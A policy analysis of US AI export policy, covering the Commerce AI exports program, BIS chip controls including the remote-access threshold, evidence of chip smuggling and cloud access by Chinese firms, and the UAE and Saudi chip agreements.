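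The omission matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. Commerce wrote a special ownership rule for these models but not a safety one. Applicants must say who will own and operate each package, so officials should be able to tell whether the customer will receive the weights. Officials could also ask for misuse test results, since models are already a separate layer in every application.

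Hosted models allow more protection against misuse, but foreign buyers have reason to be wary of them. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, foreign buyers lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for nineteen days, until 1 July. Companies were finishing their applications to the export program at the time.

### The first 33 packages

Commerce approved 33 packages in the first round, about 42% of applications. They are led by 19 companies, several of which lead more than one, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The lead companies include Microsoft, IBM, the data software company Snowflake, and the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks. Armada (2026), a San Francisco company that markets "sovereign" AI infrastructure, announced that it was a leader too. The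 lead company does not have to supply the hardware, so its identity is a poor guide to how many chips a package would send abroad. Unsuccessful applicants can revise their proposals and reapply.

The second route, which opened on 30 November, is for "on-demand" consortia that companies form to pursue a particular sale. These consortia need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. Commerce offers them the same support as it offers pre-set consortia, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*.

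On-demand deals could be easier to screen for security risks, because the application concerns a known opportunity and probably a known buyer. They could also undermine the goal of exporting a full American stack, because a customer that wants only chips could get government support to buy them and then run any models it chooses.

### What approval is worth

BIS gives priority to licence applications related to approved packages. This could be valuable, since the Mondaq article mentions reports of large backlogs and staff departures at Commerce. Priority moves an application up the queue but does not change the legal standard, and Commerce does not promise that BIS will grant the licence. If BIS has too few reviewers, faster service for approved packages could mean longer waits for other exporters or less careful reviews.

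Some sellers will gain little from priority for their license applications. BIS's November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but BIS exempted companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company putting chips in its own data center in Malaysia may therefore have no application to speed up.

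Applicants could also ask for federal loans, guarantees, equity investment, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which typically covers losses from events such as a host government seizing an investment. Approved applicants get priority in referrals to the agencies that provide this support, but each agency still applies its own lending rules.

One of these agencies is the Export-Import Bank, the government's export credit agency, which calls its offer for AI sales ExportAI. Export credit lowers a foreign customer's cost of buying American goods. The bank can lend to the customer directly or guarantee a private bank's loan, so that the US government bears much of the loss if the customer defaults. A government with little money may value this financing more than a quick licence, particularly if a Chinese competitor also offers a loan.

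The diplomatic support consists of introductions to foreign officials, places at government events, and advocacy for particular bids. The administration has also started related efforts, including sending American technical experts abroad and financing AI purchases through a new fund backed by the World Bank, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Opens Next Phase of AI Export Program, Invites Industry Proposals*.

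The State Department launched its own initiative, Pax Silica, in December 2025. Governments that join agree to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. The declaration is political, so membership does not replace an export licence or commit anyone to buy an American package. But it gives Washington a forum to discuss supply and security with some of the governments whose companies want American chips, and it could make those governments more willing to buy.

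### Would the deals happen anyway?

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published in June 2026 before Commerce had approved any packages, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) accepted the program's strategic logic but warned that it might mostly be credited with deals that American companies would have closed anyway. They want the administration to run the program as economic statecraft, using government support to bring about sales that serve a national purpose and that companies would not pursue on their own.

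The government's main argument for AI exports is that they strengthen American influence. William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary of Commerce for International Trade, said in a March press release from the Department of Commerce (2026) that continued American leadership in AI depends on exporting to allies. When the application window opened, he added that the program would support well-paid jobs and help ensure the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology and standards. The executive order goes further, calling for the worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models" in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. According to MeriTalk, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that such efforts are critical to keeping Chinese chips and AI from gaining influence around the world.

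Outside supporters make a similar case. *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a public comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, describes the program as a strong opportunity to cement America's lead over China and lists American advantages in chips, cloud computing, software and capital markets. These advantages are real, but they also support Winter-Levy and Tawil's worry, because the stronger American companies are, the more likely they are to win customers without federal help.

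Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If one of those governments buys the approved package next year, the Commerce Department could count the sale as a success even if Salesforce's existing relationship with that government would have led to it anyway. The program could make more difference for a smaller company with few contacts abroad, or in a country where private banks will not finance the purchase.

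The call for proposals requires applicants to describe their competitors and the support they want, but not to prove that they need that support or explain what would happen without it. Applicants may also submit evidence of demand, such as a letter of intent from a buyer. This evidence makes a sale more believable, but it may also mean that the company had already nearly closed the deal.

*America's AI Exports Program*, from the Institute for Progress, warns about deals with too little demand. It urges the Commerce Department to look for evidence that customers will keep using a project at the proposed scale, and not to put geopolitical signaling ahead of commercial sense. It cites the one-gigawatt data center that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. The paper suggests offering smaller systems where appropriate and, where necessary, prioritizing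 packages that address buyers' worries about sovereignty and privacy, for example by placing infrastructure in the buyer's country.

These criticisms suggest that public money and diplomatic effort should go only to sales where the customer will use the product and the government can remove an obstacle to the deal, such as when a ministry prefers American technology but cannot find financing for it on terms as good as a Chinese loan. A rich buyer that has already chosen Nvidia would not need this support, although it might still need a licence.

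The announcement of 33 packages does not support either side, because approval does not come with a contract. Later sales will not settle the question either. Comparing approved applicants with those Commerce turned down would help, but the comparison would be biased if the department had chosen the companies most likely to succeed anyway. The on-demand route could provide better evidence because each application concerns a particular sale. Commerce could record at the outset whether a Chinese company had made a firm bid, whether private lenders had refused to finance the purchase, and what the American company would do without support.

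## Which countries may receive AI chips, and who may use them remotely

BIS licenses the chips in an export package separately. Since January 2025 it has published two different rules for controlling chips outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, limited how much computing power each country could buy. The Trump administration's remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, sets no national limits and depends mainly on who uses the chips.

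### The AI Diffusion Rule

According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could receive unlimited quantities. BIS would presume denial for Macau and 23 arms-embargoed countries, including China. All other countries fell into a middle tier, with an allocation of 790 million TPP each.

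An Nvidia H100 has 15,832 TPP, so the allocation came to about 49,900 H100s per country. A country whose government gave the US government satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice that. Nvidia's newer B300 has about 54,000 TPP, so the basic allocation was only about 14,600 B300s.

Buyers could get around the cap in two ways. A single buyer could import chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Larger operators could apply for trusted status, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. A company from the United States or a close partner could become a "universal" validated end user and build data centers in most of the world under one authorization. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than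 7% in any one country elsewhere. Companies from middle-tier countries could apply for "national" status, which covered specified locations and amounts.

These terms favored American cloud companies. The national cap applied only to operators without trusted status, so an American company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than the total available to ordinary buyers there. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system to wartime rationing and warns that middle-tier companies without trusted status would race one another for their country's quota. A single company with trusted status could get more than six times as much computing power as the whole national allocation.

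Officials can enforce caps without knowing who is using the chips, which is an advantage. If Malaysia's ordinary buyers can hold only 50,000 H100s, Chinese customers cannot rent more than that from them. The exemption for small orders weakened this protection, because thirty front companies each buying 1,700 chips a year could have imported another 51,000.

The main objection was that rationing would push middle-tier countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, toward China. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from American partners as well as industry. China's limited chip supply weakened this objection. Huawei's whole projected output for 2026, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, would fill the basic allocations of fewer than 18 countries even if none of it stayed in China. The objection was more convincing as a warning about trust, because a government that has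 to compete for a quota has a reason to look for other suppliers, even if they can deliver only a few thousand chips at first.

Nobody found out which effect would have been larger. Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The replacement, which took eighteen months, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

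### The remote-access rule

The new rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data center in any foreign country if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. In practice, most of these companies are Chinese. BIS will decide applications case by case.

The threshold in chips is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

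Because BIS set the threshold in computing power, customers will reach it with fewer chips as the chips improve. The National Law Review calculates that 223 of the newer B300s would exceed it, as would four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each. Under earlier guidance, from May 2025, exporters were to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. If an H100 and its share of the servers and cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts, 758 of them need only about one megawatt.

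A capable developer can do a lot with 758 H100s, although WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training the model took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At the same speed, 758 chips would take about five months. The figure excludes experiments and failed runs, and newer models may need far more computing power. Still, a threshold several times higher would have let a Chinese company train a model like V3 in a few weeks without anyone needing a licence.

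The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", separate sites that share work and resources as a single system. It also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight quote BIS as explaining that a customer from an unrestricted country counts if it trains models for a D:5 company or supplies models to one. The rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or posts for online shops and social media, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.

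Under a second test, in force since October 2023, BIS requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" from a D:5 country or Macau. BIS now says this always included data centers where such a company has remote use of more than half of the total computing power. This older control has no minimum size.

### One data center with mixed customers

Suppose a Malaysian company runs 4,000 H100s in Johor. Its customers are a Malaysian bank, a European drug company and the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. The subsidiary counts as Chinese because of its parent.

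| Capacity open to the Chinese developer | TPP | Share of the Johor site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 chips | 9.5 million | 15% | Below the new threshold |
| 800 chips | 12.7 million | 20% | New control applies |
| 600 chips in Johor and 300 at a linked site | 14.2 million | 15% | New control applies, because the sites count together |
| 2,100 chips | 33.2 million | 52.5% | Both controls apply |

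If the company had only 1,000 chips and rented 600 to the Chinese developer, the total would stay below 12 million TPP, but the older control would apply because the developer would be using 60% of the site.

If the drug company were using its chips to train a model for a Chinese firm, that capacity would also count. WilmerHale's description suggests that BIS would combine the access of two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 chips each. But BIS's preamble refers to access for "an entity", in the singular, so an operator might argue for counting each customer separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise the counting method in their comments on the rule, which are due by 19 January 2027.

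The rule also leaves gaps. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators without any operator passing the threshold, provided the sites did not work as one system. This would be a poor way to train a single large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but it would be adequate for many smaller experiments or for running finished models. The company could also rent chips in the United States, because the rule covers only data centers abroad. American authorities could still reach the hardware and the operator, but the company would get the computing power.

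### What operators must do

A chip supplier must obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer checks. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. This presumption gives a data center operator a strong reason to answer if it wants more chips, but much less reason if it already has all the chips it needs. Suppliers must also tell buyers that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's authorization, according to the National Law Review.

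In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, notes that confidentiality agreements bind most data centre operators. He adds that colocation companies, which provide buildings and power for other firms' machines, may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power.

Data centers that already exceeded the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". It is unclear what this means, and WilmerHale point out that BIS did not say which prohibition such a licence would lift. BIS also set no deadline for its own decisions on these applications, and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists as an open question what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer before the deadline.

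BIS's reading of the older control may also make some past deployments violations. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Many companies relied on that advice. BIS now says that supplying a data center mainly used by a Chinese company has needed a licence since 2023, and that violators should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. An operator deciding whether to disclose its Chinese tenants must therefore weigh the benefit of a future licence against the risk of admitting an old violation.

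### The five new licence countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS says the risk of diversion is higher than normal in these countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. When it reviews applications for these five, BIS will consider how well each country runs its own export controls and cooperates with American enforcement. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries where exports to any buyer now need a licence, though the United Arab Emirates has special terms.

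The exemption for American-owned companies depends on the supplier reporting the parties and the type and number of chips to BIS each month. The exemption covers only this licence. If Microsoft owned the data center in Johor, it would still need a licence to give a Chinese developer remote access to 800 H100s, because the control on remote access has no exception for American operators.

The effect on a country therefore depends heavily on whether it is one of the five. A Polish or Indian company without Chinese customers was subject to a cap under the Diffusion Rule, but its location now does not trigger a licence requirement. A Malaysian university could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year under the old small-order exemption, but now needs a licence to buy even one. But Malaysia no longer has a fixed cap, so BIS could approve far more than 50,000 H100s there if it trusted the buyers.

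The controls are hard to reconcile with Washington's willingness to consider direct sales of H200s to Chinese buyers. The Federal Register text limits total shipments of such a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers, and it requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100. A Chinese company might apply to buy thousands of H200s for use in China while a Malaysian operator applies to rent 800 to the same company. BIS can justify this if it examines the direct buyer more carefully, but it cannot easily argue that chips are more dangerous because they are in Malaysia.

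### Evidence of remote use

Remote use by Chinese companies is better documented than smuggling, partly because most of the industry thought it was legal. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under American restrictions, rented access to Nvidia A100s through third parties. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers.

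Patel also said Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. This is more than twice the 1.4 gigawatts in more recent reports, so Patel's figure probably includes projects still planned or under construction. Neither figure shows how many operators are over the threshold, because not all of the capacity uses AI chips.

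Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers depend on this access. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the rule, and its forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which may not happen under case-by-case licensing. But the forecast is consistent with the Institute for Progress's estimate that China can use about a million H100-equivalents through foreign clouds.

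### Evidence of smuggling

Estimates of smuggled chips are much less certain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). Researchers can't count these shipments directly, so they infer the total from press reports, court cases, resale markets and trade data. The range is wide enough to support quite different policies, because smuggling would be a minor source of China's computing power at 10,000 chips and a major one at 300,000.

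Even the median is far below the estimate for foreign clouds. The comparison is imperfect because the estimates cover different years, and one counts chips while the other counts computing power. But it supports the view in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the cloud had become the easiest way for restricted companies to get around limits on chip exports.

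Prosecutions give firmer evidence, but about much smaller numbers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that they had illegally exported or tried to export. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips. The guilty pleas prove that organized smuggling took place, but they are little help in estimating the total, because a single case could be most of the trade or a small part of it.

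The allegation that has drawn the most attention in Southeast Asia concerns Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore that buys Nvidia chips. American officials are examining whether it helped Chinese customers evade export controls. Megaspeed denies this and says it takes its obligations under US rules seriously, according to UA.News' *Malaysia urges data centers to comply with US AI chip rules*. Malaysian agencies are investigating its local subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister responsible for trade, said in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* that he had not seen documents showing that data center tenants had traded or re-exported chips, but the inquiry was unfinished, so his statement does not clear the company.

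The American government had reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which relays an article by TechCrunch. Even if that is true, it shows only that officials suspected the company. If Megaspeed kept its chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies, the case would depend on BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule, whereas sending the chips to China would be diversion under any reading.

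Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December that the company had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Huang also said he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Nvidia could have complied even if its chips were smuggled, because a manufacturer can sell lawfully to a distributor that later breaks the law. But Huang's testimony makes it hard to argue that smuggling is negligible.

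### Can BIS enforce the rule?

BIS will have to review licenses for five more countries, process applications from existing data centers, read monthly reports and investigate hidden Chinese ownership. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects. BIS was probably already struggling with a smaller workload, given the reported backlogs and staff departures at Commerce.

BIS also said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. If so, BIS, which must enforce the rule, may not have wanted it in this form.

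The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose large fines. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List, according to the BIS *News and Updates* page. This was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. But the penalty came about four years after the shipments, which took place in 2021 and 2022, and a Chinese developer could train several generations of models in that time. A fine of twice the goods' value would also deter a smuggler who makes a 50% profit on each sale only if the chance of getting caught were above one in four, leaving aside the threat of prison or of losing the right to export.

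Adding a company to the Entity List is quicker, but BIS made no additions in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). It had added 143 entities in March, September and October 2025. By late November 2026, the United States had blacklisted several companies in Southeast Asia, and Malaysia had promised to tell data center operators not to host them.

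The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly let it control access to chips over a network, which suggests it once thought it needed new authority. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill in January 2026, and Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats behind the Senate version. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate acts. It could also cover access to chips in American data centers, which the November rule does not. In early December, Congress was also weighing stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter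 AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, another bill, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a message. For example, a trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 400 kilometers away. A chip in Johor could reply that fast, but one in mainland China couldn't because it would be more than 1,800 kilometers away.

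A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may have left the country or the network may be congested. The method also fails if someone extracts the key from the chip or keeps the machine offline, though a chip that stops answering would give inspectors a reason to visit.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, opposes the bill. Its president, John Neuffer, said in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that Congress should not mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and that rushing could damage trust in American chips. This is a reasonable argument for testing the technology before requiring it everywhere, but it is less persuasive against a trial in the five countries where BIS already sees a high risk of diversion.

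Location checks would help only against smuggling. They would not detect a Chinese company renting 2,000 H100s in Johor, because the chips would be where the licence said they were. To enforce the limits on remote access, BIS has to know who the customer is, and it mostly depends on operators for that information.

### Reactions in the five countries

Malaysia has more to lose than its neighbors, according to CIMB, a Malaysian bank. The Straits Times reports that in CIMB's worst case, the rule would disrupt data centers for six months and delay a quarter of the capacity under construction, lowering economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That loss is modest for an economy growing at about 5%, but the disruption could be severe for operators in Johor that built for Chinese tenants. Investors and lenders there are reassessing their risks, The Straits Times reports.

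The Malaysian government says it will comply. In July 2026 it introduced further requirements for exporting or transshipping American AI chips, and it plans to make data centers report how many controlled chips they import. But Johari said that the United States, as the producer, should check buyers and tell Malaysia which companies intend to bring in chips. BIS is relying on customer checks in Malaysia, where Johari's ministry does not yet have details of operators' customers in China.

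Little evidence so far suggests that the rule has pushed Malaysia toward Chinese suppliers. Malaysia was considering Huawei chips for its sovereign cloud before the rule, and in November it accepted American support for the project. It has also said it is working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling. Huawei was considering selling its chips in Latin America months before BIS added Brazil to the list, so a future sale there would also be weak evidence of a reaction to the rule. Evidence from Indonesia and Thailand is even more limited. The rule took effect only a few weeks ago, and large data center contracts take longer than that to change.

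The first useful evidence will probably come from BIS's licensing decisions. If BIS approves ordinary Malaysian and Brazilian buyers within a few months, they will have little reason to accept Huawei's weaker chips and uncertain deliveries. Long delays would give Huawei a chance to win these buyers, even if BIS eventually approved them. Malaysia's planned reporting rules may not reveal a shift to Huawei, because data centers will have to declare only chips subject to US export controls.

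## The Gulf agreements, from Microsoft and G42 to Qatar

The United States has made its largest conditional chip deals in the Gulf. In 2023, BIS began requiring licences to export restricted chips to the whole region because it had seen Chinese companies obtain them through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Less than three years later, it let the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy the same chips without a licence. Microsoft's investment in the Emirati company G42 was the first test of what a Gulf buyer would give up to get American AI.

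### Microsoft and G42

G42 is an AI and cloud group in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser. The company used Huawei equipment, owned a stake in ByteDance and worked with the Chinese genomics company BGI during the pandemic. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 because of its alleged ties to China's military and intelligence services. G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government.

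G42 had already begun to withdraw from China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and two months later G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments. These promises covered only G42. Abu Dhabi funds including ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China, according to the political economist June Park, who spoke to the business news service EnterpriseAM in late October 2026.

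Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed what Microsoft called a binding agreement on security, backed by assurances to the U.S. and Emirati governments. They told Reuters that they would check who used the data centers and would not let Chinese firms train models there. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London. Reuters also reported that the two governments had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology, so enforcement would have started with Microsoft acting against a company it partly owned.

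Smith said a second phase could bring advanced chips and perhaps model weights to the UAE. That worried Republican committee chairmen Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, who in July 2024 asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before the deal went further. In its coverage of the deal, Reuters also mentioned American officials' concern that AI systems could make it easier to engineer chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The officials were warning about AI in general and did not allege that the UAE had a weapons program.

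In December 2024, Axios reported that the Commerce Department had licensed advanced chips for a Microsoft-operated data center in the UAE. Microsoft had to deny access to personnel from countries under a US arms embargo and to anyone on the Entity List. The ban covered the Chinese government, people physically in China, and staff of any organization headquartered there. Because it included people physically in China, it presumably applied to network access as well as entry to the building.

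These limits were a reasonable response to the fear of Chinese access, but not to the officials' concern about weapons, because a malicious customer from a friendly country could have complied with all of them.

In November 2025 Microsoft said that licences issued under the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. Licences issued in September 2025 covered the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, as newer GB300 chips. If Microsoft calculated these equivalents by total processing performance (TPP), the total is about 26,000 H100s, roughly half of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed ordinary buyers in the whole country.

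### The May 2025 agreements

President Trump toured the Gulf in the week that BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus of AI data centers that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. G42 would build it, and American companies would operate data centers there and sell cloud services across the region. In return, the UAE promised stronger protection against diversion and matching investments in American AI infrastructure. It reaffirmed this commitment in 2026, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

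The official announcement did not include the number of chips. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

Stargate UAE is the first large project on the campus. G42 is building the 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The companies planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. If a current Nvidia chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the first phase would hold some 100,000 chips and the full site 500,000. American officials promoted the campus as a base for serving nearly half the world's population, so most of its users may be outside the UAE. The operators' checks on foreign customers will therefore matter at least as much as whether Emirati customers can be trusted.

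That same month, Saudi Arabia launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia said Humain would buy several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. In November 2025, Humain agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's xAI.

Export licences lagged behind the announcements. The Commerce Department did not approve chips for G42 and Humain until November 2025, when it allowed each company the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Counting each GB300 as one B300 chip, that is about 119,000 H100-equivalents per company. This is a lot of computing power, but Humain's allotment is only about a tenth of the chips it had said it would buy. The department said both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements but did not publish the details.

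| Project | Chips promised | Chips authorized | Chips installed | Operators and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | No target announced | Equivalent of 81,900 A100s by late 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s by November 2025 | Microsoft, for its cloud customers |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | 100,000 a year, according to Reuters | 35,000 GB300s in 2025; no fixed limit from July 2026 to 6 April 2027 | No official count | G42 and Core42, for their own use and their customers |
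| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt, or roughly 500,000 chips | No licence needed by OpenAI or Oracle since July 2026 | No official count; first 200 megawatts planned for 2026 | OpenAI and Oracle, for their customers |
| Humain | Several hundred thousand over five years | 35,000 GB300s | No official count | Humain and partners such as xAI, for their customers |

The last two columns are the least certain. By July 2026, the Emirati ambassador in Washington had announced that a first batch of new American AI chips had arrived, according to Gulf News. Without the batch's size or recipient, the announcement shows only that deliveries had begun. The published licence terms also give little detail about which customers G42 and Humain may serve.

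The UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain received equal approvals in 2025, but G42 now has much broader access. Park attributes the gap partly to defense ties, since the UAE is one of two countries that Washington calls a Major Defense Partner. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and Park says it is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. Ties to China explain less of the difference, because both countries' ties have troubled Congress.

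### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which also includes Japan and South Korea (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). No other Arab country is in A:5. The Emirati minister Saeed Al Hajeri called the change a sign of international confidence in his country's export controls (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) points to two other reasons for Washington to loosen its controls, namely the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran and revenue for American technology companies.

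BIS exempted members of A:5 from its chip licence requirement, so the move would have opened chip sales to every buyer in the UAE. To prevent this, BIS kept the licence requirement for the country and exempted the approved recipients listed in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Some of these recipients can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for military and dual-use goods going to close partners.

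| Recipient | Advanced chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | No | None |
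| Everyone else in the UAE | No | No | Not applicable |

The government's approval does not cover state-owned companies or contractors. The chips' final recipient and all end users must be on the list, so G42 cannot use its status to buy chips for an unlisted company. An unlisted company could probably still rent computing power from G42, because export rules generally define an end user as someone who receives the goods, and a cloud customer does not receive the chips.

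The rule sets no limit on how many chips G42 can buy before the deadline. In a single order, G42 could in principle buy more than the 35,000 chips it was previously approved for, and any chips delivered by 6 April would stay in the UAE after the exemption expired. G42 therefore has a reason to buy quickly, although Nvidia's production and the power available in Abu Dhabi may limit how many it can install.

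BIS expects G42 and Core42 to become American companies by April or apply to keep their status. It does not explain what becoming American involves, but they might have to move their headquarters, accept an American parent or change their shareholders. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring. The rule's introduction suggests that becoming American would be enough, but a note to the list says both approvals expire automatically unless BIS issues a further notice.

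Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Ordinary licence applications can also go to the Pentagon and the Energy Department. The new procedure doesn't mention either department, though Commerce could still ask for their advice. BIS estimates that the rule will spare exporters only about 50 licence applications a year, but one application can cover thousands of chips.

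### Chemical and biological controls

BIS restricts licence exceptions for countries in D:3, mainly for controlled goods that could help make chemical or biological weapons, including certain chemicals, pathogens, fermenters and reactors. Taking the UAE out of D:3 lifted those restrictions. For example, a company could now send a controlled fermenter to a trade fair in Dubai under an exception for temporary exports, if it meets the other conditions.

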